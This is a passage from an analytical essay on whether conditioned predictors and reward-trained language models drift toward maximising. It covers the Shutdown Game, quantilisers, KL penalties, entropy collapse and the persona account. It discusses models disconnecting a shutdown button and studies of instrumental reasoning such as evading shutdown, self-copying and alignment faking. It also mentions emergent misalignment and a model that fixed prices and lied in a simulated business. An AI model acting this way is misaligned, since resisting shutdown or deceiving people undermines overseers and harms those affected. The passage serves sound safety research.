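The result also depends on shutdown being rare. A commenter on the essay suggested letting the supervisor press the button at any step. If there is a 1% chance of a press at each of 500 steps, a player who leaves the button connected reaches the end less than 0.7% of the time. Suppose again that 1% of players disconnect it at the start and that half of those who reach the end win. Disconnecting the button makes a win about 152 times as likely, so conditioning on a win raises the probability of disconnecting it from 1% to 61%. With 100 steps, that probability rises only to 2.7%. The commenter concluded that these models will seldom deal with a rare threat but can learn to deal with one that stops nearly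 everyone.

Douglas thought the example would probably also break if the supervisor had to take two actions in a row to shut the player down. The likely reason is that the first action would warn the player. If 1% of players respond to the warning by disconnecting the button, and 99% of the rest are shut down, conditioning on a win raises the share who disconnect it to just over 50%.

Another objection is that people will ask for results that nobody has achieved. If players almost never reach a certain score with the button connected, conditioning on that score strongly favours disconnecting the button. If no recorded game reached the score, P(success) is zero in the records and the formula is undefined, so the network's behaviour depends on how it generalises. The commenter expected a network that had learned how shutdown works to infer that the button must be disconnected. Douglas expected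 an action that was unlikely in the records to remain unlikely, even if the network could predict that it would help. Neither tested this. Chen and colleagues found that they could sometimes set a target above every score in the data, as in the game Seaquest, and took this as evidence that the model can extrapolate.

Douglas suggested lowering the temperature to suppress rare actions. At a temperature of 0.5, a 1.01% chance of disconnecting the button falls to about 0.01%. But a low temperature favours whichever action is already more likely. In the game with 500 chances of shutdown, it would raise the probability of disconnecting the button from 61% to 70%.

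### Lucky winners

Winners also include players who took bad risks and were lucky. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that are equally common in the data. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 in half of cases, but loses enough in the rest to average −2.5. The third also loses on average, and never gives exactly 1. Among players in the data who received 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third gambled. A predictor conditioned on receiving 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, although the safe action would always give it 1. More data would not help, since the predictor already describes those players correctly.

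Paster and colleagues prove that conditioning achieves a goal reliably only if knowing that a player reached the goal reveals nothing about the player's luck. Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded games so that a game's group gives no information about chance events. It then labels each game with its group's average reward, and the developer asks for a high average. On a scale where 1 is the best possible score, ESPER got 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary conditioning got −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

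This remedy could remove the property that Douglas valued. Suppose the method divides players of the Shutdown Game into those who disconnect the button, whose average chance of winning is 50%, and those who don't, whose average is 49.5%. A developer who asks for the higher average gets a predictor that always disconnects the button, as a maximiser would.

### Plans that need several good moves

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the central limitation of Decision Transformers as difficulty with *trajectory stitching*, which means combining good parts of different records. Suppose one recorded driver takes a fast road to the station and a slow one from there to the airport, while another takes a slow road to the station and a fast one to the airport. No recorded trip is fast all the way, so a model asked for a fast trip may not combine the two fast halves.

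*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure that occurs even when the records contain the best plan. In its card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart gives a 50% chance of winning, whatever the player chooses next. Every other sequence loses.

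If the recorded players choose at random, those who start with a heart win half of their games. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter, because most of them play a heart later. Twice as many winners therefore started with a heart as with a diamond, so a predictor conditioned on winning plays a heart first with probability 2/3. But if it plays a diamond first, it always wins, because every winner who started with a diamond played two more. Favouring a heart makes sense only if a random player will choose the other two cards. The predictor wins 2/3 of its games, while the random players win 3/8 and a maximiser wins all of them.

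Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The predictor's forecasts of the recorded players' later actions differ from the actions it would produce itself. This does not involve a cycle of preferences. The researchers expect it to make simulated agents too cautious, avoiding any strategy that works only if they make several good moves in a row.

The other failure they discuss is the *auto-suggestive delusion*, which Ortega and colleagues described in 2021. Suppose an expert trader can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and always buys or sells at a profit. A model learns from records of these trades, but the records do not include what the expert knew. When the model predicts the expert, a purchase is evidence that the share will rise. When the model chooses the action itself, it buys or sells at random and loses money on half of its trades, but it still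 predicts a profit, as though its own choice were evidence too.

Douglas and colleagues give a similar example for language models. A model that does not know who wrote a research paper might guess "Maxwell". Once the name is in the text, the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author and build on the mistake.

In an experiment to measure the effect, a small network was trained on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, while the other five changed. The experts knew the whole code, but the network could learn only the fixed part and had to guess the rest. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, a player who flips each one once has tried only four of the eight possible combinations. The network still predicted with near certainty that the padlock would then open, because it always had for the experts.

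In the full game, the divergence between the network's predicted chance of success and the true chance was 1.386 after training on the experts. It fell to 0.177 after further training on the network's own attempts, with each failure labelled as a failure. The success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so the extra training mostly corrected the network's predictions about its attempts and did little to improve the attempts themselves.

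Neither failure comes from predicting the data badly, so a larger model trained on more of the same data would still have them.

### Retraining on wins

A developer can go further by conditioning a predictor on success, letting it play, and training it on the games it wins. The new predictor then behaves by default as the old one did when conditioned on success, and conditioning it again selects for success a second time.

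In the Shutdown Game, the odds of disconnecting the button start at 1 to 99. Each round multiplies them by the same ratio, the chance of winning with the button disconnected divided by the chance of winning with it connected.

| Games ended by shutdown if the button stays connected | Odds multiply each round by | Disconnecting after one round | Rounds until disconnecting passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
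| 1% | 1.0101 | 1.01% | About 457 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11% | 44 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.98% | 7 |

Another commenter on Douglas's essay predicted this outcome. Repeating the selection removes the influence of luck, and players who disconnect the button are always slightly overrepresented among the winners. The commenter added that if the original games come from a program trained by reinforcement learning, the records will already contain maximising behaviour.

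Douglas and colleagues prove a general theorem for games with a limited number of steps, in which the agent sees the current state and either succeeds or fails at the end. If the first predictor gives every action some probability in every state, repeated conditioning and retraining converges to an optimal policy. With a single choice, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to

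P₀(a) · P(success | a)ᵏ,

where P₀ is its probability at the start. As k grows, any action with less than the best chance of success disappears. With several choices, the proof works backwards. The last action becomes optimal first, after which the chances of success for the action before it settle at their best values, and so on to the start.

In the three-card game, a predictor conditioned once on success plays a diamond first with probability 1/3. Another round raises this to 1/2, and further rounds to 2/3 and 4/5. Repeated selection for success therefore turns a predictor into a maximiser in the limit. Even then, if several actions are equally good, the final policy divides its probability among them in the same proportions as the first predictor did, so the original data still influences its behaviour.

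The theorem assumes exact probabilities, which a finite number of games cannot provide. Suppose the developer plays the Shutdown Game 10,000 times per round, with a 1% chance of shutdown. About 5,000 games are wins, and the player disconnected the button in about 50 of them. Selection adds about half a game to that number, while chance typically changes it by about seven in either direction. In a predictor that copied these frequencies exactly, the probability of disconnecting could easily fall to zero in the early rounds, and further retraining would not raise it again.

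Douglas and colleagues tested retraining using noughts and crosses. They trained a small network on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and played it against an opponent that moved at random. Then they retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| Network | Score when moving first | Score when moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not conditioned | 0.573 | 0.333 |
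| Conditioned on winning | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| Conditioned, after one round of retraining | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Conditioned, after two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 |

After the first round, the network scored 0.725 when moving first without conditioning, close to the 0.713 that conditioning had produced before. The theory predicts this, since retraining should make the conditioned behaviour the new default. The second round added little, and the scores remained well short of perfect play, which would beat a random opponent almost every time. The researchers' measure of incoherence did not fall steadily either, going from 4.48 to 4.05 and then to 4.63 for games in which the network moved first. The theorem requires it to fall only in the limit, so the experiment shows improvement from retraining but not convergence to a maximiser.

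### Limiting selection on purpose

If more selection brings a predictor closer to a maximiser, a developer could fix in advance how much selection to apply. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such a design, the *quantiliser*. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take and how often. A 0.1-quantiliser ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10% of the distribution, where more common actions are proportionally more likely to be picked.

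Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal version. If D(a) is the probability of an action in the base distribution and q is the fraction kept, the quantiliser takes action a with probability

- D(a)/q if a is above the cut-off,
- whatever probability remains if a is at the cut-off,
- 0 if a is below it.

A quantiliser that samples from the best fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before selection. If human traders do hidden damage worth £100 a day on average, a quantiliser that copies the best 10% of their actions will do at most £1,000 a day on average. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises Taylor's proofs that this limit holds and that no strategy within it gives more utility than quantilising. A maximiser has no such limit, so it might choose a profitable trade that people hardly ever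 make and that crashes the market.

Quantilisers are related to conditioned predictors. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes quantilising as conditioning the base distribution on the event that the chosen action is in the top fraction. Conditioning on success similarly limits how much more likely any action can become, because P(a | success) can never exceed P(a)/P(success). In the original Shutdown Game, players win about half their games, so conditioning on a win can at most roughly double the probability of any action. In the version with 500 chances of shutdown, they win only 0.8% of games, so the limit rises to about 121 times the action's original probability. Demanding an unprecedented score loosens the limit in the same way, because P(success) becomes tiny.

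A quantiliser can resist shutdown more often than a conditioned predictor. In the original game, disconnecting the button has the highest expected utility and makes up 1% of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantiliser therefore disconnects it 10% of the time and a 0.01-quantiliser does so every time, while the predictor does so 1.01% of the time. The quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility, so even a tiny advantage puts an action at the top. Quantilising gives strong protection only against actions much rarer than q. If one player in a million disconnected the button, a 0.01-quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000 games.

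A developer might try to get the same protection from a maximiser by subtracting a penalty for unusual actions from its utility. Carey's *When to use quantilization* objects that such an agent tends to settle on one action, which may be the one that does enormous hidden harm. A quantiliser avoids this by deliberately randomising over many actions, including some it ranks below others, which a maximiser of the same utility function would not do.

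Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a one-legged robot to hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward. Programs trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilisers. Compared with plain imitation of the human demonstrations, a 0.01-quantiliser did much better on the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse on the other two. Carey also shows that quantilising gives the best guarantee only if there is a limit on how far an action's true value can exceed its stated reward. If the only limit is on how far the true value can fall below the stated reward, either imitation or maximising the stated reward gives a better guarantee. With no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guaranteed minimum.

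Repeated decisions also weaken the protection. If a 0.1-quantiliser makes ten separate decisions, the limits multiply, so some series of ten actions could be up to 10 billion times as likely as in the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* addresses this by applying quantilisation to the choice of a policy for the whole series.

Quantilising the output of a language model also takes a lot of computation, because a program has to generate about a hundred answers on average to get one from the model's top 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this improves the output too little to compete with training a larger model for longer. According to a reply, quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that do not start from a generative model, for tasks where the training data are safe and a little filtering is enough.

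*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still recommends agents that do a limited amount or type of optimisation, to protect against bad behaviour that people fail to notice in training. It warns that a crude version could leave an agent unable to make long-term plans. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could preserve the two failures described in their paper by choosing training data that leave a powerful simulated agent mistaken about what it can control. In reward training, developers can make a similar choice about how hard to select. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that training makes the best 23% of the original model's answers more likely when the penalty for departing from that model has a weight of 0.1, and only the best 1% when the weight is 0.001.

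## What does training with rewards change?

Developers seldom release a pure predictor. Post-training usually includes rewards, which may come from a model of people's preferences or a program that checks answers to maths and coding problems. By the averaging argument, a reward on its own favours always giving the best answer. But developers often also penalise the model for moving away from the base model, so the best policy still depends on what the base model learned from text.

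### The best policy under a penalty

Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability for a text x, π(x) the new model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training aims to maximise

Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the *KL divergence* between the two models, which is zero if they agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how much the expected reward must rise to justify a given difference between them.

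To find the best policy, write r(x) as β · ln e^(r(x)/β), so that the reward fits inside the logarithm, and define

π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The objective then becomes

β · ln Z − β · Σ π(x) · ln(π(x)/π*(x)).

Z does not depend on the new model. The remaining sum has the same form as the extra log loss of a wrong report, so it is zero if π matches π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies the base model's probability for each text by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole series of steps.

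Suppose a question has two possible answers and the better one earns one more point. The table shows how often the best policy gives the better answer.

| Base model's probability for the better answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% |
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 18% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus an extra reward of β · ln π₀(x) for each text. It also proves that the best policy is unique and gives some probability to every answer the base model might give, and concludes that the model cannot collapse onto a single answer. This guarantee is weak, however, because the probability can be very small. If two answers are equally likely under the base model and β is 0.1, the worse one appears only about once in 22,000 attempts after training.

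If every answer gets the same reward, training leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged. A program that gets the same reward for soup, fish and salad will still order them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The cyclic choices among the three restaurants would also remain, as long as the reward did not depend on the choice of restaurant.

Willingness to be shut down is less secure, because resisting often brings a little more reward. Suppose that in the original Shutdown Game a win earns one point and 1% of the recorded players disconnected the button. The best policy then disconnects it 1.05% of the time if β is 0.1, 1.6% if β is 0.01 and 60% if β is 0.001. Lowering β therefore has much the same effect as repeatedly retraining a predictor on its wins.

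### Rewards as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayesian updating, which multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by how well it explains new evidence, then rescales the results. Here the base model supplies the starting probabilities and e^(r/β) represents the evidence. Hubinger and colleagues write that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a weak one amounts to taking the evidence as close to absolute truth.

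A ban on swearing is a simple example. Setting the probability of every text that contains a swear word to zero and rescaling the other probabilities gives the base model conditioned on not swearing. A developer can get the same result without further training by generating text from the base model and discarding any that contains a swear word.

On this reading, a reward-trained model is still a kind of predictor, but training has changed which text it predicts. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for language models. They note that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model's output, while some methods that fit a model to a target distribution without maximising reward work about as well as methods that maximise reward with the penalty. One can include the penalty in the reward and describe the whole process as maximisation,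 but the reward then depends on the model's own probabilities, as the log score does. Korbak and colleagues see nothing in the theory of reinforcement learning that would motivate such a reward.

The Bayesian reading is mathematically correct, but it does not make the model any less like a maximiser. Both descriptions apply to the same policy, which at a β of 0.1 almost always gives the best answer. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β and does not yet explain why, in experiments, reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

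If a developer drops the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The model would write the best poem it could and give that same poem to everyone who asked for one. One best answer may be enough for a translation, but a model that puts all its probability on that answer no longer shows how unsure it is.

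Real training stops well before either optimum, which may matter more than the penalty. According to Hubinger and colleagues, an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the base model. In one set of experiments they cite, a model trained with the penalty scored higher on the stated reward at the same distance from the base model, but no higher on what the developers wanted.

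### Predicting and acting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well the base models Llama 2 and OLMo, and versions of them post-trained on human feedback, predicted nine collections of text ranging from Wikipedia to chat logs. The post-trained versions predicted all of them worse, including the chat logs. They still did not catch up after the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same collections, so the decline was not easy to reverse.

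The post-trained models were much better at predicting their own text. While writing it, they gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, they were slightly less certain than the base models.

Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a post-trained model's answers to a prompt, nearly twice the share for the base model. When asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, one model repeated several long passages, which the researchers call *anchor spans*, word for word and in the same order in nearly all of its answers. The base models' answers had no such fixed sequence of passages, even though the researchers had adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used a similar variety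 of phrases overall.

Their explanation is that an agent carrying out a long task has to be able to predict its own later actions, so it keeps to familiar approaches, while a predictor has to stay uncertain wherever human writers are unpredictable. If that is right, no single model can be the best at both acting and predicting. The experiments show that these models became worse predictors and more repetitive, which fits the later finding that post-trained models are easier to beat at rock-paper-scissors. But they don't show that acting well requires these changes. Repetition can also come from practice, since a person who has explained Python to a hundred classes tends to fall back on the same sentences.

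### Loss of randomness in reasoning models

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks whether the model's final answer is right. During this training, researchers track the randomness of the model's output by measuring its *entropy*, the quantity that an entropy bonus rewards. Entropy is zero when the model always writes the same token after a given text.

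*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. In nats, that is roughly the change from a 95/5 split between two words to a 99/1 split. The cause is a feedback loop. Training makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives, and later rewards can only reinforce what it already does. If two answers are equally good, the one the model happens to write more often is reinforced more.

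*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that this *entropy collapse* may be one of the central challenges in scaling up post-training. Explanations of its cause differ. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three practical factors: the limit on how far one update can move a probability, the use of answers from an earlier version of the model, and the variety of the training problems. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the objective itself and says that the penalty for leaving the base model only counteracts it and that developers must tune this penalty carefully. These explanations are compatible, because expected reward is highest for a policy with little or no randomness, and the practical details affect how quickly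 training moves towards one.

The obvious remedies have worked poorly. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse without preventing it. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), adding an entropy term with a fixed weight is not enough either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the policy produces it, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If soup had a reward of 5, fish 3 and salad 2, a program trained this way would order soup 50% of the time, fish 30% and salad 20%.

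Low entropy is poor evidence that a model is a maximiser, even though a less random model may look more like one. Training can settle on a mediocre answer and stop exploring before it finds a better one. *Revisiting Entropy* also found that the models with the most severe collapse were the worst calibrated, so some of their certainty was unjustified. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), the reward was for low entropy alone and did not depend on whether answers were right or on any other result in the world. The models still became better at reasoning, presumably because they already tended to favour correct answers.

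### Instrumental goals

A maximiser should also pursue *instrumental goals*, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, because they help with almost any aim. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for these goals in 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. They gave each version the same 76 tasks, which covered evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and other deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained that kind of reasoning.

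| Stage of post-training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

For a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% in the final version. So reward training did not steadily increase instrumental reasoning, and much of the early rise came before that training started.

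The evidence is stronger for the final drop than for the peak. Each task accounts for 1.3 percentage points. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final version's answers but only 55% at step 200. The tasks also measure what a model writes, not what it does. The experiment cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have hidden some of the plans of a model trained to reason at length.

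Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a reward for solving maths problems gives a model little direct reason to gain resources or deceive anyone. That seems right, and it limits what we can infer from the result about rewards for long real-world tasks, where money, access and time do help. They add that training may have made the model less likely to express such reasoning without removing its ability to do so.

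### A maximiser or a character

Two competing accounts of reward training make different predictions. In the first, rewards gradually turn the network into an agent that pursues whatever earned them. In the second, which Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, the network learned from text to portray many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

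| Situation | If the model has become a maximiser | If post-training has selected a character |
|---|---|---|
| Training teaches one bad habit | The habit appears where it would pay | The model acts like someone who has that habit |
| Several answers are acceptable | Any mixture of the best ones is possible | The mixture reflects what the character might say |
| Someone orders a shutdown | The model resists if being off costs it reward | The model complies or resists as the character would |
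| The text is not a conversation with the Assistant | The model may still steer towards its goal | The model predicts the text much as the base model would |

The best evidence for the character account comes from models trained to write insecure code. Models that learned to do this in answer to ordinary requests went on to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. This did not happen when the requests in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that sneaking a flaw into someone's program suggests a malicious character, while supplying a flaw on request suggests an obliging one. A maximiser has no obvious reason to make that distinction. But these models learned from examples of code, so the result is weaker evidence about long training with rewards.

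Studies of models' internals support the same conclusion. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. One comparison of base and post-trained models found that under 1% of the features it examined were new.

The coin-flip test is harder to explain, because the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a higher probability to the result that led to the task it liked, as we would expect from a network with a preference about its future input. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations: the network itself has taken on the Assistant's preferences, it has learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes. The test does not distinguish between these, but it is evidence against the extreme view that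 post-trained models are still pure predictors.

Critics of the character account often picture the network as a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously because networks trained only with rewards have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games. Those networks had no characters to draw on, so their goal-directed play must have come from the rewards. Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility between the shoggoth and the character account, in which a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging. None of the characters would want to keep users talking, but the system as a whole would behave as if it did, and a developer who examined only the characters would miss this behaviour.

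They expect that a large increase in reward training would give goals from outside the characters more opportunity to develop. They did not notice their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuitive impression and say the evidence overall does little to decide between the views.

The penalised-reward formula suggests that the two accounts may be partly compatible. Suppose the base model gives a probability of 1% to a character who cheats on tests, and cheating always earns one point more. With a β of 1, the best policy portrays the cheat 2.7% of the time, so the original mixture of characters largely survives. With a β of 0.1, that rises to 99.6%. The model is still portraying a character from its training text, but the reward has selected that character for its results. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions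 to maximise profits, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. Either account could explain this, because ruthless managers are also common in books.

### Imitating one person

If rewards are what push a model towards maximising, a developer could try to avoid them. Biddulph (2026), in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, proposes an AI that does, as closely as possible, what one particular person would do. A base model already imitates people approximately, and Biddulph thinks a little more training could make it imitate a chosen person reliably. It would share that person's aims almost by definition. It could also work faster and more cheaply than the person and run as many copies at once, and Biddulph thinks this would be enough to transform society.

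The proposal builds on *Guardian Angels*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025) about models that emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. Gwern argues that describing the user in a prompt is not enough and the model must keep learning from them. One expected benefit is security. A general assistant may obey an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email, but a model that acts as one specific person should ignore it, because that person would find it absurd to take orders from a stranger's message.

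Biddulph assumes that the imitation is faithful on any mental task and that the most capable AIs are all pure simulators of this kind, but acknowledges that labs could simply use reinforcement learning. Biddulph also accepts that such a system might not be as capable as possible, and that powerful simulators could still be very harmful and destabilising. Gwern says guardian angels cannot solve the larger problems of alignment, and rates the essay's overall correctness as only "possible".

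Imitating one person would remove the disagreements between writers that can make a model's choices cyclic, but it would keep the person's own inconsistencies, such as the usual answers to Allais's two questions. It would not guarantee corrigibility either, because most people would object to being switched off for good, and a faithful copy might too. Log loss can only fit the copy to situations in the person's records, which will not include being one of a thousand copies.

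Gwern also wants the model to do the user's work better than the user could. A developer might achieve that by rewarding better work. The penalised-reward formula would then apply again, with the imitated person in place of the base model, so the model would resemble that person less as the developer lowered β.
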